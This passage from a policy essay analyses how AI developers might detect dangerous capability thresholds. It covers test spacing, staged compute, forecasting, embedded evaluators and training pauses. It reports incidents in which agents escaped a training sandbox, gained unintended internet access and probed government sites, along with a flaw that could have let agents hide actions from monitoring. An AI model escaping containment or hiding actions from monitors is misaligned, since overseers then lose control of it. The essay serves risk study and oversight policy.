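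Cotra concluded from METR's November report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not go that far, but the words "observe or expect" in its policy allow it to act on a forecast before a trend is clear. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, so if it had waited for them, it would have decided after much of the faster research had taken place.

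Relying on expectations allows an earlier decision but makes it harder to check. METR could compare its own analysis of past scores with Anthropic's, but the 10 November filing does not identify the future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publishing the company's forecasts of future models' performance, so when those models arrive, outsiders will have no published forecasts to compare with their results.

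## Whether a dangerous threshold could be crossed unnoticed, and what would reduce the risk

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI research by mid-July 2026, almost four months before the company told investors that it had met it. No catastrophe followed, but a company could pass a more dangerous threshold in the same way. The case for taking this possibility seriously rests on four premises:

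1. Some capabilities arrive without anyone having foreseen them.
2. Dangerous capabilities can be among them.
3. Tests can miss a dangerous capability or find it too late.
4. Serious harm or runaway progress can follow before anyone responds.

Every extra premise makes an argument less certain. If these four were independent and each 70 percent likely, the probability that all are true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. But they aren't independent, because a capability that appears suddenly is more likely to emerge between two tests and leaves less time to respond. The true probability would therefore be higher than 24 percent.

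### Objections and replies

Many past surprises came from poor measurement. A finer score often shows progress long before a model passes a test, and the people Epoch AI surveyed forecast the 2025 result on FrontierMath almost exactly. But better measurement may not remove most of the surprise, because those forecasts concerned tests that already existed, and none of the methods works for a capability that nobody has named. Even people with inside information have had to revise their expectations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, and gave this as one of two reasons for slowing down.

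Developers watch the most dangerous areas closely, which should make surprises there rarer. Causing mass harm also usually takes more than knowledge. Making a biological weapon, for example, requires materials and laboratory practice. Cyberattacks are the clearest exception, because an attacker needs little besides software. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview became good at writing exploits through general improvements in coding and reasoning, so training a model to program better may also make it better at hacking.

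AI research is another exception. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a harmful successor, even if it could do little harm itself. Barnett warns that this danger may be less apparent than the danger from a model with immediately harmful abilities. A company might therefore study a model's knowledge of viruses carefully but not recognize its skill at designing AI experiments as a risk.

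Testing has had some success. Anthropic recognised what Mythos Preview could do before releasing it to the public, and OpenAI restricted Astra while it was still in development. However, the risk now begins before release, and Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced its restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. A model can also cause harm while it is being evaluated, as happened in July 2026. The successes are a biased sample too, because a capability that every test missed would not be recorded.

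The premise about runaway progress is the most disputed. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* discusses one thing that could slow such progress, a shortage of training data. AI can write many mathematics problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and use them to train later models. This is much harder for skills that can't be checked quickly, such as choosing a promising research direction. But code is easy to check, and AI companies employ experts who could judge the rest of AI research. The shortage might therefore slow the feedback loop only after AI had taken over much of the programming in AI research.

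A shortage of chips might not stop the loop early either. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gives an important role to improvements made after pretraining, since developers can try many of them without training a new model from scratch.

People can respond quickly once they notice a problem, but they may be unable to undo it. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If a government ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, that government might be unable to prove to others that every copy was gone. Barnett also thinks it may be impossible to know in advance when AI development will pass the point after which governments can no longer restrain it.

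### Gradual and sudden progress

How much warning people would get depends partly on whether AI improves gradually. Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today.

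Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, someone will usually have built one that does it slightly worse. Many companies are looking for improvements, so they are unlikely to miss a very large and easy one. The first dangerous models should therefore come after weaker ones that earn money, attract attention and cause smaller accidents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects sharper change. One of his main examples is human evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and built on a similar plan, but only humans went to the Moon. Another is a nuclear reactor, where a small change determines whether a chain reaction dies out or grows exponentially. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI companies deliberately work on every useful skill. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that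 no event would act as a fire alarm for human-level AI, because experts would still disagree about the signs shortly before it arrived.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on "AI as Normal Technology", put more weight on how slowly people adopt new technology. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra says one of Narayanan's reasons is that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before their makers can improve them. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Society would then see failures in limited use long before it depended on the technology.

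| View | Expected warning signs | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual improvement (Christiano) | Weaker models do the same thing less well and cause smaller accidents | A dangerous model whose predecessors came nowhere near |
| Slow adoption (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Failures in limited real-world use | Serious harm from a model that hardly anyone has adopted |
| Sharp change (Yudkowsky) | Few signs, and experts disagree about them | A long series of near misses that most experts recognise |

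In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tested their judgement against each other by estimating the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8 percent and Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. But a Google DeepMind system had finished one point short of gold the year before, so the result came earlier than Christiano expected but was not a sudden jump in capability.

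The events of 2026 give all three views some support. AISI had tracked rapid improvement in AI hacking for two years before Mythos Preview, as Christiano would expect, though the model's predecessor had written only two working exploits for Firefox. Slow adoption protects hospitals and power grids from unreliable AI products, but it gives much less protection against attackers, who need nobody's approval to try a new tool, or against an AI company that uses a new model for its own research within days.

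Gradual progress is also less reassuring than it was in 2018. Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so even if progress is smooth, a developer could have only a few months between the first clear sign of danger and the danger itself.

### How far apart tests can be

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

This comes to a factor of about 1.8 over three months and 3.2 over six. To be sure that a model will still be below a threshold at the next test, the developer has to stop or add safeguards when the current score reaches the threshold divided by that factor, which is 56 percent of the threshold for a three-month interval and 31 percent for a six-month interval.

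Developers choose the interval between evaluations. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new evaluations at least every three months, and the October 2024 version allowed up to six months between them.

Suppose a company decides that a model able to complete 100-hour hacking tasks would be dangerous. The table shows the highest time horizon at which the company could safely wait for the next test. The third column allows a month to install safeguards. The last column also allows for measured horizons being too low by a factor of 2.3, the possible error that ErnestScribbler found in METR's figures.

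| Time between tests | Growth only | With a month to respond | With measurement error too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83 hours | 68 hours | 30 hours |
| 3 months | 56 hours | 46 hours | 20 hours |
| 6 months | 31 hours | 26 hours | 11 hours |

The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's software tasks. If they did equally well at hacking, a company following the most cautious column would already need to test monthly. A company that tested every six months should have acted when its models reached 11 hours.

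These margins are also sufficient only if capability grows at a constant rate. If AI research sped up until the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, capability would grow 3.2-fold in three months instead of 1.8-fold, and the old three-month margin would last only six weeks. An intelligence explosion would shorten the doubling time repeatedly, so a company would have to keep widening its margin or shortening the time between tests.

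A jump in capability can exceed any margin fixed in advance. A margin of 3.2 is enough only if capability grows less than 3.2-fold before the next test, and the company cannot prove that it will grow that slowly. Whether a margin is enough also depends on the measure. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a threefold margin would have covered the rise in mild software crashes, but not the ninetyfold rise in working Firefox exploits. A margin cannot be calculated from a score of zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

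More frequent tests limit how long a jump in capability goes unnoticed, though they don't make the jump smaller. If a jump is equally likely at any moment and the next test detects it, it will on average go undetected for six weeks with tests every three months and about two weeks with monthly tests. A developer that expects jumps should therefore care less about the exact margin and more about what the model can access in the weeks before the next test.

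### Testing earlier and growing in smaller steps

Developers can avoid testing too late by testing checkpoints during training. The 3.6-month doubling time is a poor guide to how often they should test, because it describes the trend across finished models, while a single run takes a model from random weights to the frontier in a few months. Developers would do better to space tests by the amount of training completed, and to test more often once a checkpoint approaches the previous model's capability level.

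Elicitation is the main cost of testing pretraining checkpoints, because testers have to fine-tune a copy of each one before they can learn much from it. If fine-tuning costs 1 percent as much as the original training, doing it for ten checkpoints adds 10 percent to the cost of training. Trials with human volunteers are far too slow to repeat for every checkpoint. Checkpoint tests also can't show what a later RL stage will add, so the developer has to keep testing through that stage.

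A developer can also test a finished model before its own staff use it widely. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a short version of this, but a day is enough only for automated tests and a first look by experts. A longer review keeps the company's researchers from using their best tool, and the more useful the model is for research, the more this delay slows their work. Companies will therefore be most tempted to shorten the review when they are closest to the threshold for accelerating AI research.

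Some tests will miss dangerous capabilities, so a company can also monitor what a model does while people use it. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, using roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Such monitoring can reveal a capability only when the model uses it, but it shortens the response time from months to minutes.

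Of these measures, only increasing compute in steps might make the jumps themselves smaller. OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning in 2026. According to its *Pacing our model development*, it kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller training and testing continued.

The extra compute needed depends on the size of the steps. If a developer trains a separate model at each step, with r times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together use about 1/(r − 1) as much compute as the last one.

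| Increase at each step | Extra compute for the earlier models | Steps to reach 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% | 7 |
| 3 times | 50% | 5 |
| 10 times | 11% | 2 |

If the company spends two weeks testing after each step, threefold steps also add ten weeks. It can avoid most of the extra compute by using checkpoints from one long run as the steps. Neither method guarantees small jumps in capability. Baherwani and colleagues found that some skills appear abruptly within a run and at different times in different runs, so a smaller model may lack an ability partly by chance.

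### Acting on a forecast

A company that expects a model to cross a threshold can respond before it has clear evidence. This helps when tests are late or the response takes time to prepare. OpenAI did this in August, when it slowed down on preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack, and Anthropic did it in November, citing its expectations for future models.

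Acting on forecasts leads to false alarms. Suppose a company tightens security whenever it sees at least a 20 percent chance that its next model will cross a threshold. Even if its probabilities are accurate, up to four in five of these alarms may prove unnecessary. That is acceptable if the response is a few weeks of stricter security, but much harder to accept if it is a long halt. A company can also avoid the rule by not making forecasts that would trigger it, so the rule works better if someone outside the company can check the forecasts.

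Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a speed limit instead. Each company would work out how fast it could safely advance under its current procedures and commit not to go faster. Nobody would have to predict which capability will come next, but companies would need a good measure of the pace of progress. Forethought allows an exception when the company would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Without the word "demonstrably", every company could claim the exception, and even with it, someone independent would have to judge the evidence.

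### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Embedded evaluators can find capabilities that ordinary pre-release tests miss, because they can see training records and unreleased models that those tests leave out. They also make it harder for a company to resolve every uncertain result in its own favour. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, audits, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

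Outsiders with deep access have found faults that a company had missed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a review. One could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

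Outside evaluation takes up the company's staff time and risks leaking its trade secrets. When a company removes evidence to protect those secrets, as Anthropic did with METR's report on acceleration, the public sees less of the evidence. There are also few evaluators, and METR's study of one threshold at one company took 11 weeks. More evaluators would not help with a capability that nobody inside or outside the company thought to test for.

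Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly to relying on voluntary measures. Amodei hopes that good practices will spread as companies compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race too. If so, competitors could copy all of Anthropic's practices and still be unsafe.

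### Pauses

Pauses address the last premise by giving people time to respond. OpenAI paused twice in 2026. The first pause, in late July, stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August the company announced better security and monitoring for its sandboxes, the isolated computer environments where it tests unreleased models.

On 20 September, a configuration error gave limited internet access to an agent that was supposed to have none. OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit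 pause" again.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Reuters, the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October. This was a good use of the pause because the test resembled the failure that had caused it. But a more capable model might find escape routes that these agents could not.

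On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its president, Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. They gave this cost as a reason for shared rules, so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

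The pause probably slowed progress only slightly. Training resumed six days after the announcement, and at METR's doubling rate, six days without any progress would leave a company about 4 percent behind where it would have been. Expensive chips may also have stood idle. The reason for the pause matters more than its length. OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed in practice, not because a scheduled test showed that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Christiano could count the incident as the sort of early accident he expected. The incident also shows that OpenAI's advance tests of its safeguards had missed a gap that an agent then found.

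Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. At METR's rate, a six-week delay forgoes about 30 percent growth in time horizon, if all other progress also stops. Delaying pretraining has an advantage over restricting a finished model, because there is no model yet to steal or misuse.

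Longer pauses need wider agreement. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but he thinks companies have to slow down. The Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes the central dispute as whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Slowing down could allow time for better alignment and for security around biological laboratories, but it would also delay AI's benefits to medicine and science. Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

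Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that each company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They favour perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

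Checking compliance may become harder with time. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, which inspectors could monitor. But Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In two years, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 at the lowest rate and about three at the highest.
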